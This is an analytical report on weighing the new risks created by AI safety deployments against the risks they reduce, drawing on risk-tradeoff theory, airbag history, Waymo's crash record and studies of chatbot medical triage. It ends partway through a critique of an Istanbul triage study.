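# Weighing the new risks of AI against the risks it is deployed to reduce

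## How a safety measure can create new risks

Organisations increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce risks. Hospitals use it to sort patients by urgency, firms that make DNA to order can use it to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and software companies use it to find flaws in their programs before attackers do. Such a system can do what its operators want and still cause harm that would not have happened without it. A patient may wait too long because the software rated her case as mild, or an attacker may get hold of the flaw-finding tool. Deciding whether to deploy the system therefore means weighing these new risks against the risks it is meant to reduce.

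Lawyers and economists who study regulation worked on this problem long before it arose with AI. Graham and Wiener (1995) supplied the two basic terms in *Risk vs. Risk*: the target risk, which a safety measure is meant to reduce, and countervailing risks, which the measure creates or increases. Sunstein (1996), in *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, calls these "regulated" and "ancillary" risks. The terms apply only where safety is the declared purpose. A chatbot used for amusement may be dangerous, but it has no target risk to weigh that danger against.

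Net risk is the sum of the countervailing risks minus the reductions in the target risk and in any other risk the measure happens to lower (an ancillary benefit). A measure that makes people safer overall therefore has a negative net risk. The calculation only makes sense if every change in risk is measured against the same baseline, either what would happen without the AI system or what would happen with the best alternative to it.

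*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) compares countervailing risks to iatrogenic injury, the harm done by medical treatment. Its best evidence comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which reviewed more than 30,000 records from over 50 hospitals in New York State. Treatment had injured the patient in 3.7% of hospital stays, and 14% of those injuries were fatal, or roughly one death in every 200 stays. The reviewers had to separate the effects of treatment from those of disease, which is hard because the sickest patients are the frailest and also receive the riskiest treatments. Anyone who investigates a death after an AI system gave bad advice has the same difficulty separating the effects of the advice from other causes.

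The study also found that 72.3% of the injuries did not come from a physician's error. Wiener mainly blames the way hospitals divide up their work, especially units that fail to share information, and expects the same problem among government agencies that each manage one risk.

None of this means that safety measures usually backfire. Wiener thinks three decades of risk regulation almost certainly did more good than harm, and admits that some claims of countervailing risk are exaggerated. In *Redistributing Risk* (1985), an early statement of the problem, Whipple also accepts that many safety measures, perhaps most, work without conspicuously shifting risk.

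### The case of airbags

To protect an adult in a serious crash, an airbag has to inflate in less time than a blink, and anyone too close is hit with the force of the inflation. A rear-facing seat in the front of the car puts an infant that close, and hard braking can throw an unbelted child just as near. An airbag could therefore kill a child in a minor collision that would otherwise have hurt nobody.

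Wiener's figures come from *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997), a rule issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets safety standards for cars. By then, driver-side airbags had saved an estimated 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved an estimated 164 lives and killed 32 children. Driver-side airbags had saved about 79 people for each one they killed, and passenger-side airbags only about five. A proposal that NHTSA issued alongside the rule, under the same title, adds one elderly passenger to the deaths and gives a net total of 1,612 lives saved. That total is correct, but it doesn't show how much worse the passenger-side airbags performed.

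The deaths and the lives saved are also known from different kinds of evidence. Investigators identified the deaths crash by crash, but the lives saved are a statistical estimate, and no one can say which 1,500 drivers would have died. The same will often be true of AI systems. For example, a family can name a patient whom medical software failed, but the patients it saved appear only as a difference between two rates.

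Running totals can also mislead because child deaths from passenger airbags were rising fast, from one in 1993 to five in 1994, eight in 1995 and 18 in 1996. NHTSA projected that if every car had the airbags of the day, and neither their design nor people's habits changed, passenger airbags would each year save 714 people aged 13 and over and kill 128 children.

NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010) attributes a little over 290 deaths in minor and moderate crashes since 1990 to frontal airbags. Nearly 90% of these deaths were in vehicles built before 1998, and only one was confirmed for 2008. By then, manufacturers had redesigned the bags, and parents had moved their children to the back seat. The share of parents who thought it safe for a child of eight or under to ride in front of an airbag fell from 78% in 1996 to 18% in 2002. The size of a countervailing risk depends on the design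 of the safety measure and on how people respond to it, so an estimate can go out of date quickly.

### Who suffers the new harm

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the new harm is the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. *What's the Risk in Risk?* (Esty, 1996), a review of their book, explains the four combinations. Each has a plausible counterpart in AI.

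A risk offset occurs when a measure creates the same kind of harm it reduces, in the same group of people. Cars that use less petrol are cheaper to run, so people drive more and use up part of the petrol saved. Triage software would produce an offset if it caught some heart attacks that nurses overlook but missed others that nurses would have caught, among the same group of patients.

A risk transfer moves the same kind of harm to other people. If residents block a waste incinerator, the operator may build it in a neighbourhood with less political influence. Triage software trained mostly on one population's records might shorten dangerous waits for that population and lengthen them for another.

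Graham and Wiener use the term "risk substitution" for cases where reducing one risk exposes the same people to a different harm. Putting less chlorine in drinking water lowers the risk of cancer but raises the risk of infection for the people who drink it, and a chapter in their book concludes that the harm from infections would probably outweigh the reduction in cancer. Software that reads medical scans might find tumours earlier but also flag harmless spots, leading to unnecessary biopsies for some of the patients it screens.

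The last combination, a different harm to different people, is a risk transformation. A ban on asbestos prevents cancer in people who would have breathed the fibres, but it might cause more road deaths because asbestos was also an excellent brake lining. An AI tool that finds software flaws may protect a company's customers from data theft, but an attacker could use the same tool to shut down a hospital's computers, endangering patients who are not the company's customers.

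Whether a new risk counts as an offset or a transfer depends on how finely one divides the population. Passenger airbags clearly transferred risk from teenagers and adults to children. Driver airbags produced an offset if drivers are treated as one group, since they protected some drivers and killed others. But ten of the 19 drivers killed were women no taller than 5 feet 2 inches, who tend to sit close to the wheel. If short women are treated as a separate group, the airbags partly transferred risk to them.

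### How the measure does the harm

The four types don't explain how the harm comes about, which anyone trying to prevent it needs to know. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), Rascoff and Revesz distinguish four ways it can happen.

A direct effect comes from the measure itself. For example, workers who remove asbestos from a school stir up fibres that would otherwise have stayed in the walls. Similarly, an AI system's false alarm can call a nurse away from a sicker patient.

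A substitution effect occurs when people, firms or attackers switch to an alternative. When the US government banned cyclamate sweeteners as a possible cause of cancer, consumers turned to saccharin, which then came under the same suspicion. Similarly, a DNA buyer who expects one firm's screening software to stop an order could go to a firm that does not screen.

The third route is the lulling effect, in which a safety measure raises risk because people take less care once they feel protected. Rascoff and Revesz take the idea from the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who argued that child-resistant caps led parents to stop keeping medicines out of reach. The same effect would occur if a doctor read a scan less closely because software had already analyzed it.

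Finally, a safety measure costs money, which may leave people or institutions less able to protect health. A hospital that pays for triage software may employ fewer nurses.

Graham and Wiener use "substitution" to mean a different harm to the same people, whatever the cause, but Rascoff and Revesz use it to mean a switch to an alternative, whatever the harm and whoever suffers it. From here on, the word has only the second meaning.

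Rascoff and Revesz regard the causal link as strongest for direct effects and weaker for the other three. For AI, this affects which tests are useful. A trial on stored records can show how often triage software rates patients wrongly, but not whether nurses will stop checking or buyers will change suppliers. Those outcomes depend on what people do after the system is introduced.

Scholars dispute whether a safety measure's cost creates new risks by making people poorer. Rascoff and Revesz report an influential estimate by the analyst Ralph Keeney that every $7.25 million of regulatory cost may induce one death, which they convert to $14.7 million in 1999 dollars. Sunstein calls the supposed link between lost wealth and mortality controversial, though a number of studies find one. Wiener objects that countervailing risks do not depend on what a measure costs, just as a drug would have side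 effects even if it were free and available to every patient. Graham and Wiener add that all government spending draws money from other uses, so this effect is not specific to spending on safety. Rascoff and Revesz answer that many decisions outside safety policy also have direct side effects on health, and nobody takes that as a reason to ignore direct effects.

The disagreement matters less in practice than it may seem, as long as the analyst counts the cost of an AI system only once. An analyst who has already subtracted the system's price in money should not also subtract the deaths that this spending might cause.

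### Misses, false alarms and base rates

Many of these AI systems are detectors, which look at a stream of cases and flag the dangerous ones. A detector can fail to flag a dangerous case (a miss) or flag a harmless one (a false alarm). In triage, these errors are usually called under-triage and over-triage. The expected number of each depends on the detector and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are dangerous.

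Suppose a detector flags 90% of dangerous cases and mistakenly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table gives the results for 100,000 cases at three base rates.

| Base rate | Dangerous cases | Caught | Missed | False alarms | False alarms per case caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 5.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 1 | about 5,000 | about 556 |

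The detector is the same in every row, but two out of three flags are right in the top row and fewer than one in 500 in the bottom row. The share of flags that are right is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)), where p is the base rate, s is the share of dangerous cases flagged and f is the share of harmless cases flagged. When p is very small, most flags are wrong, even if f is small too.

The last column also shows the break-even point. If nobody would have caught any of the dangerous cases otherwise, the detector in the bottom row is worth having only if one catch prevents more harm than 556 false alarms cause. At five minutes of staff time per alarm, that is about 46 hours of checking per catch. That would be well worth it to stop an order for a pandemic virus, but it might be far too much for a hospital ward that has to take the hours from other patients.

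However, the detector's errors are countervailing risks only if the earlier method would have avoided them. If whoever did the job before would also have missed the single case missed in the bottom row, that miss is part of the target risk that remains. A false alarm that the earlier method would also have raised is not a new risk either.

### How much new risk to accept

Wiener rejects two familiar maxims that offer simple answers. The first is the physician's "do no harm", which Ricardo Martinez, the doctor who headed NHTSA when the airbag deaths came to light, later recalled as the agency's priority. Taken literally, it would also have ruled out the driver's airbag, which saved 1,500 lives. The second maxim is to ignore side effects. The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended it in 1959, arguing that officials cannot foresee everything and need not try, since every important interest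 has some agency as its watchdog. Wiener replies that many interests have no watchdog, particularly those of the poor and of the public at large, and that the unexamined risk may be bigger than the one removed.

Wiener's rule is to choose the option with the largest difference between risk removed and risk created, or ΔTR − ΔCR, where ΔTR is the reduction in the target risk and ΔCR is the increase in countervailing risks. In an invented example, one option prevents 100 deaths and causes 20, a second prevents 90 and causes 2, and a third prevents 60 and causes none. Someone following "do no harm" would choose the third, and someone ignoring side effects would choose the first. All three would meet a requirement to do more good than harm. Under Wiener's rule, the second is best because it saves 88 lives on balance, compared with 80 for the first and 60 for the third. A countervailing risk can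 therefore determine which option is best even when it is much smaller than the benefit.

NHTSA faced choices of this kind in 1997. It proposed letting manufacturers weaken airbags by 20 to 35%, but warned that the additional deaths among unbelted people might outnumber the airbag deaths prevented. It also considered a switch that would let parents turn off the passenger airbag to protect an infant, but a driver who forgot to turn it back on would leave the next adult passenger without an airbag. The agency calculated that the switch would do more good than harm as long as misuse stayed below 7%; Chrysler thought misuse could well exceed that. The agency preferred a "smart" airbag that would hold back when a child was in the way. In Wiener's terms, this is a risk-superior option because it reduces both the target risk and the countervailing risk.

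Wiener presents the rule as a first approximation. It treats all deaths alike, although people in one survey regarded death from cancer as about twice as bad as death from a sudden injury. It also leaves out the cost of the measure, which must be subtracted from the total. And the target risk continues to do damage while the analysis is under way. Wiener would therefore study side effects only until the burden of further study outweighs the mistakes it is likely to prevent. This is circular, because nobody can tell whether the next side effect deserves study without already knowing something about its size. Wiener has no formula for resolving this, but suggests making a rough estimate first and a full analysis later, and tracking how well the rough estimates predict the full ones.

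## The baseline against which AI is judged

The net risk of an AI system depends on which baseline the analyst chooses. The usual baseline is present practice, because people know roughly how much harm it does. Another is the best alternative the same people could carry out without AI. Some critics of a new technology use perfect safety, a world in which the harm never happens.

Suppose a delivery firm's drivers injure 100 people a year, and driverless vans would injure 60. The firm could also keep its drivers and fit their vans with speed limiters, which would bring the number down to 50.

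| Baseline | Injuries under the baseline | Injuries with driverless vans | Net risk of the vans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Drivers with speed limiters | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Perfect safety | 0 | 60 | +60 |

The vans are a clear improvement on present practice, but a firm that bought them instead of the limiters would injure ten more people a year than it had to. The vans look worst when compared with perfect safety, though the drivers, who injure 100, would fail that test too. Perfect safety is a useful standard for listing the harm that engineers still have to remove, but it does damage as a test for deployment because people tend to apply it only to the new technology. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the public has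 expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

Present practice is also a flawed baseline, because it leaves out changes that would happen anyway. If the law will require speed limiters from next year, the firm's drivers will then injure fewer than 100 people, whatever the firm decides about the vans. US regulatory guidance therefore calls for a forecast of what would happen without the measure.

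### A positive balance of risks

Automated driving is the best test of these baselines, because police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades and US regulators make companies report those of automated cars. BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) also sets a well-known ethical standard for automated driving, in 20 rules written by a commission that Germany's transport minister appointed in 2016. Under these rules, the state may license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The commission calls this a "positive balance of risks", which in this report's terms is a negative net risk.

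iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, summarises the finding more strongly: automated driving is an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers do. A condition for a licence and an imperative are different things, and the baseline supports only the condition. Both versions compare the cars with human driving. By that standard the firm's driverless vans would pass, and a government could reasonably allow them. It could not reasonably insist on them, since the speed limiters would do better. "Fewer accidents" is also a looser test than "less harm", because a car that crashed half as often could still kill more people if its crashes were worse.

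### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. The newest comparison with human drivers in a peer-reviewed journal is the company's own research. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

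Waymo now publishes results on its website, using the same method, for 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it gives.

| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
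| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Because there were so few serious crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the last reduction is wide, roughly 85% to 99%, but all of it is well above zero.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. It covers passenger vehicles in the same counties and on the same types of road as Waymo's cars, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crash rates differ between neighbourhoods. They also raise the human injury rate, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. That correction is reasonable, but without it the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

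The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, provided an outside check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the operators' descriptions of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

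The human injury rate is 3.77 per million miles in Waymo's figures but 1.49 in those from IIHS. IIHS does not correct for unreported crashes, and it uses wider boundaries, counting Oakland as part of San Francisco. But it also excludes Waymo's most trivial crashes, and the two estimates of the reduction in injury crashes are almost the same, at 82% and 81%. The overall finding therefore does not depend on how one company builds its benchmark. The check is not fully independent, however, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the operators wrote the descriptions.

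The estimates for individual cities are less certain. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, the crash rate was 3% higher than for human drivers, but that figure is based on two crashes.

A subtler problem is that robotaxis often drive empty. Nearly half of the 64 crashes involved a Waymo with nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect across several operators, using crashes above a minimum severity. Someone was injured in 66% of crashes involving human-driven cars, 28% of driverless crashes, and 44% of driverless crashes in which the car had passengers. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the gap in injury rates between human-driven and driverless crashes.

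Whether to correct for this depends on the baseline. An empty car is less dangerous per mile. But if the passenger would otherwise drive, the empty miles are extra traffic. If a robotaxi covers four miles for every three with a passenger, its 68% reduction per mile becomes a 57% reduction per passenger mile. Teoh and colleagues note that enough additional traffic could cancel the benefit.

Deaths are still too rare to judge Waymo's death rate with confidence. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in one fatal crash about every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about one in the study period, and it had none. A fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none one time in three. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number is about six. Waymo counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together and reports about three, not counting any for which it has yet to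 obtain a police report. If none of the three was fatal, this is strong evidence of a lower death rate. If all three were, a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would still have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

### Harms that the average leaves out

An average can improve while one kind of dangerous behaviour goes uncorrected. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop arm out and students beside it. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought other incidents were likely.

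There were other incidents. Austin's school district had documented 19, according to a message to Waymo from Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. It described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), saying that a car would stop for a school bus, or begin to, and then drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm.

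The update may not have worked. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, added two more incidents, both in Austin in January 2026, to an investigation. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta have reported six incidents. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

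These violations affect an injury rate only if a car hits someone. They also do not prove that Waymo is worse than people at stopping for school buses, because people drive past stopped buses too. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per stopped bus encountered, for both Waymo and human drivers.

Other failures have little or no effect on the average, for different reasons. NHTSA has announced a recall because Waymo's software might slow down for a flooded road and then drive into the water, a situation too rare to change the average much. Another recall concerns cars that might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it would not include a crash in such a zone. It also leaves out robotaxis stranded in traffic by a power cut, unless the stoppage leads to a crash.

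An 82% reduction in injury crashes is a good reason to let the cars drive, but it doesn't justify tolerating the school-bus defect, because a repair should be compared with the same fleet without the repair. Austin's request to keep Waymo off the roads at school times needs a separate comparison, because it would protect children near buses but shift some passengers to human drivers, who crash more often.

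### Deploying before the cars are nearly perfect

Waymo's margin over human drivers is large. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, asked in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) whether a much smaller margin would be enough. They compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their argument for the 10% policy has five premises, the last of which is easy to overlook:

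1. Human driving kills a great many people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes a figure of 35,200 deaths on US roads in one year.
2. A car that is 10% safer than the average driver prevents a tenth of the deaths on the miles it takes over.
3. Automated cars improve faster once they are on the road.
4. Waiting postpones both the lives saved at once and the improvement.
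5. Early deployment does nothing to slow the later spread of better cars.

RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* modeled 500 scenarios. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that over 15 years, the 10% policy saved more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions. Over 30 years, it saved more lives in every combination the researchers tried, in some cases hundreds of thousands more.

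The case for deploying automated cars early depends most on the premise that road experience makes them improve faster. Suppose 35,000 people die on US roads each year and automated cars drive a fifth of the miles. Cars that are 10% safer would save 700 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 6,300. Ten years of the 10% safer cars would therefore save 7,000 lives, about as many as the 90% safer cars would save in 13 months. If early deployment brings the 90% safer cars forward by more than 13 months, most of its benefit comes from learning. Running many scenarios does not settle whether this happens, because modelers can vary the speed of learning without showing that road experience produces it.

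Waymo's record gives the learning premise only modest support, because it doesn't show the steep improvement that the argument relies on. In 2017, IIHS researchers found that the crash rate of Google's self-driving car programme, Waymo's predecessor, was 64% below that of human drivers. In 2026, they found a similar margin of 68% for Waymo. The cars now drive in more places and without a human driver, however, so the similar margins may hide real progress.

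People who make this argument also tend to treat the safety of human driving as fixed. If the human death rate fell by 2% a year, cars that began 10% safer and did not improve would lose their advantage in a little over five years. Under the same conditions, Waymo's much larger advantage would last for decades. Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that the average driver is far too low a standard, and the average does include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend the average as a measure of how people actually drive, but add that beating it does not make a car "safe". The more relevant baseline for a robotaxi is probably the taxi or ride-hailing driver it replaces, but Waymo says no public data exist for a full comparison of that kind.

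A loss of public trust could undermine the fifth premise. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian thrown into its path by another vehicle. Teoh and colleagues judge that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. In the example above, a backlash that delayed the excellent cars by 13 months would wipe out ten years of early savings. So far the damage has stayed mostly with the companies responsible. Driverless mileage at Cruise's rival Waymo rose from about 9 million in 2023 to 40 million in 2024, just after Cruise stopped. But a company with good safety statistics can still face public opposition. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that after Waymo cars killed animals in San Francisco, a city supervisor urged California to let residents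 vote on whether such cars may operate. An analyst can count the risk of a backlash as a countervailing risk, though any figure for it will be a guess.

The objection that a cheaper measure might do more is harder to answer from the RAND results, because they compare only different dates for introducing automated cars. Suppose a city can afford either to subsidise robotaxis, which would prevent two deaths a year, or to build raised crossings, which would prevent six. The subsidy would save two lives a year compared with present practice, but four more people would die each year than if the city built the crossings. If a private company pays for the robotaxis, the city can have both, and the crossings are no longer an alternative. If the city would build the crossings anyway, they become part of the baseline, and the robotaxis get credit only for preventing deaths that the crossings would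 not have prevented.

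## Missed cases and false alarms in clinical triage

The most direct risk that triage software introduces is that it will miss cases or raise false alarms. Researchers have counted both in dozens of tests, but they have rarely also counted the errors that patients, nurses or call staff would have made without the software. Triage has no equivalent of the police crash records that let researchers compare driverless cars with human drivers.

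### The 52% figure for ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, about 40 million people a day were using it within weeks. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes the first independent test. The researchers wrote 30 medical cases, each in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as blood results. Three physicians assigned each of the 60 vignettes to one or two of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The researchers collected 960 responses by running every vignette under 16 conditions, which varied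 the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether a friend or relative had offered a misleading opinion.

In the half of the vignettes that had a single right answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), each time advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 responses (65%), but these false alarms were fairly minor, since most suggested a routine appointment and none sent the patient to the emergency department.

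The 52% miss rate comes from 64 responses to only four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (acidic blood caused by a lack of insulin). ChatGPT Health missed the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in five of 32, all five in the version with laboratory results. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and found no misses in 128 responses. Including these would have lowered the miss rate to 17%. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in everyday use, because the researchers did not choose the cases to match the mix that users bring to it.

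ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a suicide helpline when a user is in crisis. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to a message that described only the symptoms of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. It appeared in none of the 16 responses when the message also included normal blood results, which are no reason to withhold a helpline number.

### Replications and newer models

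Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the test's format had produced part of the result. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, rely only on the message it was given, and ask no questions. The researchers gave the same 60 vignettes to six other leading models in several formats. On the four emergency vignettes, the models missed the emergency 17% of the time in the original format. They missed it 50% of the time when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might put them and let the models answer freely, and 21% of the time when the models answered the same rewritten messages with a single letter.

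The free-text misses were mild. In every one, the model advised same-day care, and it often told the patient to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The two AI models that scored the answers put this advice in the 24-to-48-hour category.

This doesn't show that ChatGPT Health triages well, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it. OpenAI did not offer it in their region. They also concede that a model may give different advice in a different format, so they can't tell from their design how much of the gap is due to scoring. In an earlier version of their paper, they argued that natural conversation restores accurate triage, but they dropped that claim when the fuller replication contradicted it.

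They also disagree with the original researchers about the asthma case. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for the patients ChatGPT Health under-triaged. The physician who audited the replication did not accept that the emergency department was the only defensible answer for a patient who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. If the auditor is right, 28 of the 33 misses were not clear misses. One auditor's disagreement with three physicians is weak evidence, but it is enough to make 52% a poor headline figure.

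Tests of other chatbots have mostly found fewer misses. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on 112 invented psychiatric cases. They under-triaged 5.5% of the emergencies, and 97% of all their errors were over-triage. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to raise more false alarms. All 15 ranked the cases by urgency similarly and differed mainly in their thresholds between urgency levels. A chatbot with a low miss rate may therefore be more cautious than others but no better at identifying who is in danger.

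*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The models caught between 93% and 100% of the emergencies and wrongly sent at most 4% of the other cases to the emergency department. Cai and colleagues point out that sending everyone there would also have caught 100%. Half of the test cases were emergencies, and GPT-5.6 Sol raised three false alarms for 75 catches. If only one case in 100 were an emergency, the same error rates would give about four false alarms for every catch.

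Under-triage rates also vary among recent models. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk respiratory cases, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.

### What patients would have done otherwise

These miss rates don't measure net risk. Suppose 100 people have the asthma attack in the vignette, the chatbot sends 48 of them to hospital, and everyone follows its advice. If 70 would have gone without the chatbot, it has kept 22 people from care they needed. If only 30 would have gone, it has sent 18 more. The miss rate is 52% in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers need to know what the same people would do with a search engine, a phone line or their own judgement.

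Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a trial that made such a comparison. Researchers gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot or their usual source, typically a search engine. The chatbots recommended appropriate care 56% of the time when given the full scenario directly, but 44% when participants typed in the details, which was no better than the control group. Participants often left out facts the chatbot needed. On this evidence, the chatbots had almost no net effect on triage, although they were of the GPT-4o generation and a current one might ask better questions.

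Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the online symptom checker of NHS 111, England's urgent-care advice service, on ten invented cases. Both chatbots caught all five emergencies. The NHS 111 checker missed one, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness, and offered a call from a nurse. Both chatbots, but not the checker, sent a patient with an uncomplicated kidney infection to the emergency department. Five emergencies are far too few to rank the systems, since a chatbot that misses a third of emergencies would still catch all five about 13% of the time. The comparison also covers only NHS 111's rule-based online checker, not the staff who answer its phones.

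Whether software agrees with physicians more often than nurses do depends on the product. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave the same rating as physicians to 53% of about 1,500 children, ChatGPT 4o to 76% and Grok 3 to 47%. But agreement with physicians is an imperfect measure of accuracy. In *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT matched the emergency physicians for 86% of 138 patients in Riyadh. A senior consultant reviewed 21 cases referred as disagreements and matched the physicians in only 13. Nobody reviewed the cases in which ChatGPT and the physician agreed, so any mistakes they shared went uncounted.

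A single error rate can also obscure the difference between missed emergencies and false alarms. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) cites a machine-learning system that reduced mis-triage from 1.2% to 0.9%, or three fewer errors per 1,000 patients. That gain would be modest if the three avoided errors were false alarms rather than missed emergencies.

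### Real patients in primary care

Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for studies that followed real patients forward in time. They found four, all of tools that use fixed rules or decision trees, and none of machine learning tools or chatbots. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, and over-triage from 8% to 29%.

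Much of that range comes from how the studies defined under-triage. The study that reported 2% counted a case only if the missed urgency might have caused harm. The 17.2% comes from a Finnish study of 877 patients, which counted any advice less urgent than the nurse's. A purchaser could just as accurately quote that study's other figure, which classed 97.6% of the advice as safe because most of the less urgent advice did not seem dangerous.

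None of the four studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the software, but the review's table lists adverse events as "not assessed" for all of them. Three of the studies compared the software's triage with a clinician's, for 1,303 patients in total. Even if the researchers had looked for serious harm in those patients and found none, the true rate could still have been as high as about one in 430, which would be a serious problem in a service used by millions.

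### A mortality result from Istanbul

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared Infermedica, a program that advises the triage nurse, with two standard triage scales, the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System. Nurses at a busy Istanbul hospital used each method for 6,000 patients over 23 days in 2024. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester scale (95% confidence interval 53% to 68%).

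This is not credible. The width of the interval implies that roughly 2.5% of the Infermedica group and 6% of the Manchester group died before leaving the department. In most emergency departments, well under 1% of patients die during the visit, and Boğa had excluded patients who had unstable vital signs or immediately needed life-saving treatment. Infermedica patients saw a doctor after 15 minutes on average and Manchester patients after 35, a difference that could hardly save so many people who were stable on arrival.

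The two groups also seem to have differed from the start. Boğa sorted all patients into risk categories by the same standard, based on their vital signs at admission, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses. Random allocation should have spread the high-risk patients evenly, but 20% of the Manchester group fell into the highest-risk category, compared with 10% of the Infermedica group. If the Manchester patients were sicker, more of them would have died under any triage system.

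Several other details do not fit together:

- The article describes the study as both randomised and observational.
- The ethics committee approved it seven months after data collection had ended.
- Two physicians looked for triage errors in 300 cases per group, but the results give 57 errors among 6,000 Infermedica patients, and no whole number of errors in 300 cases produces the stated rate of 0.93%.
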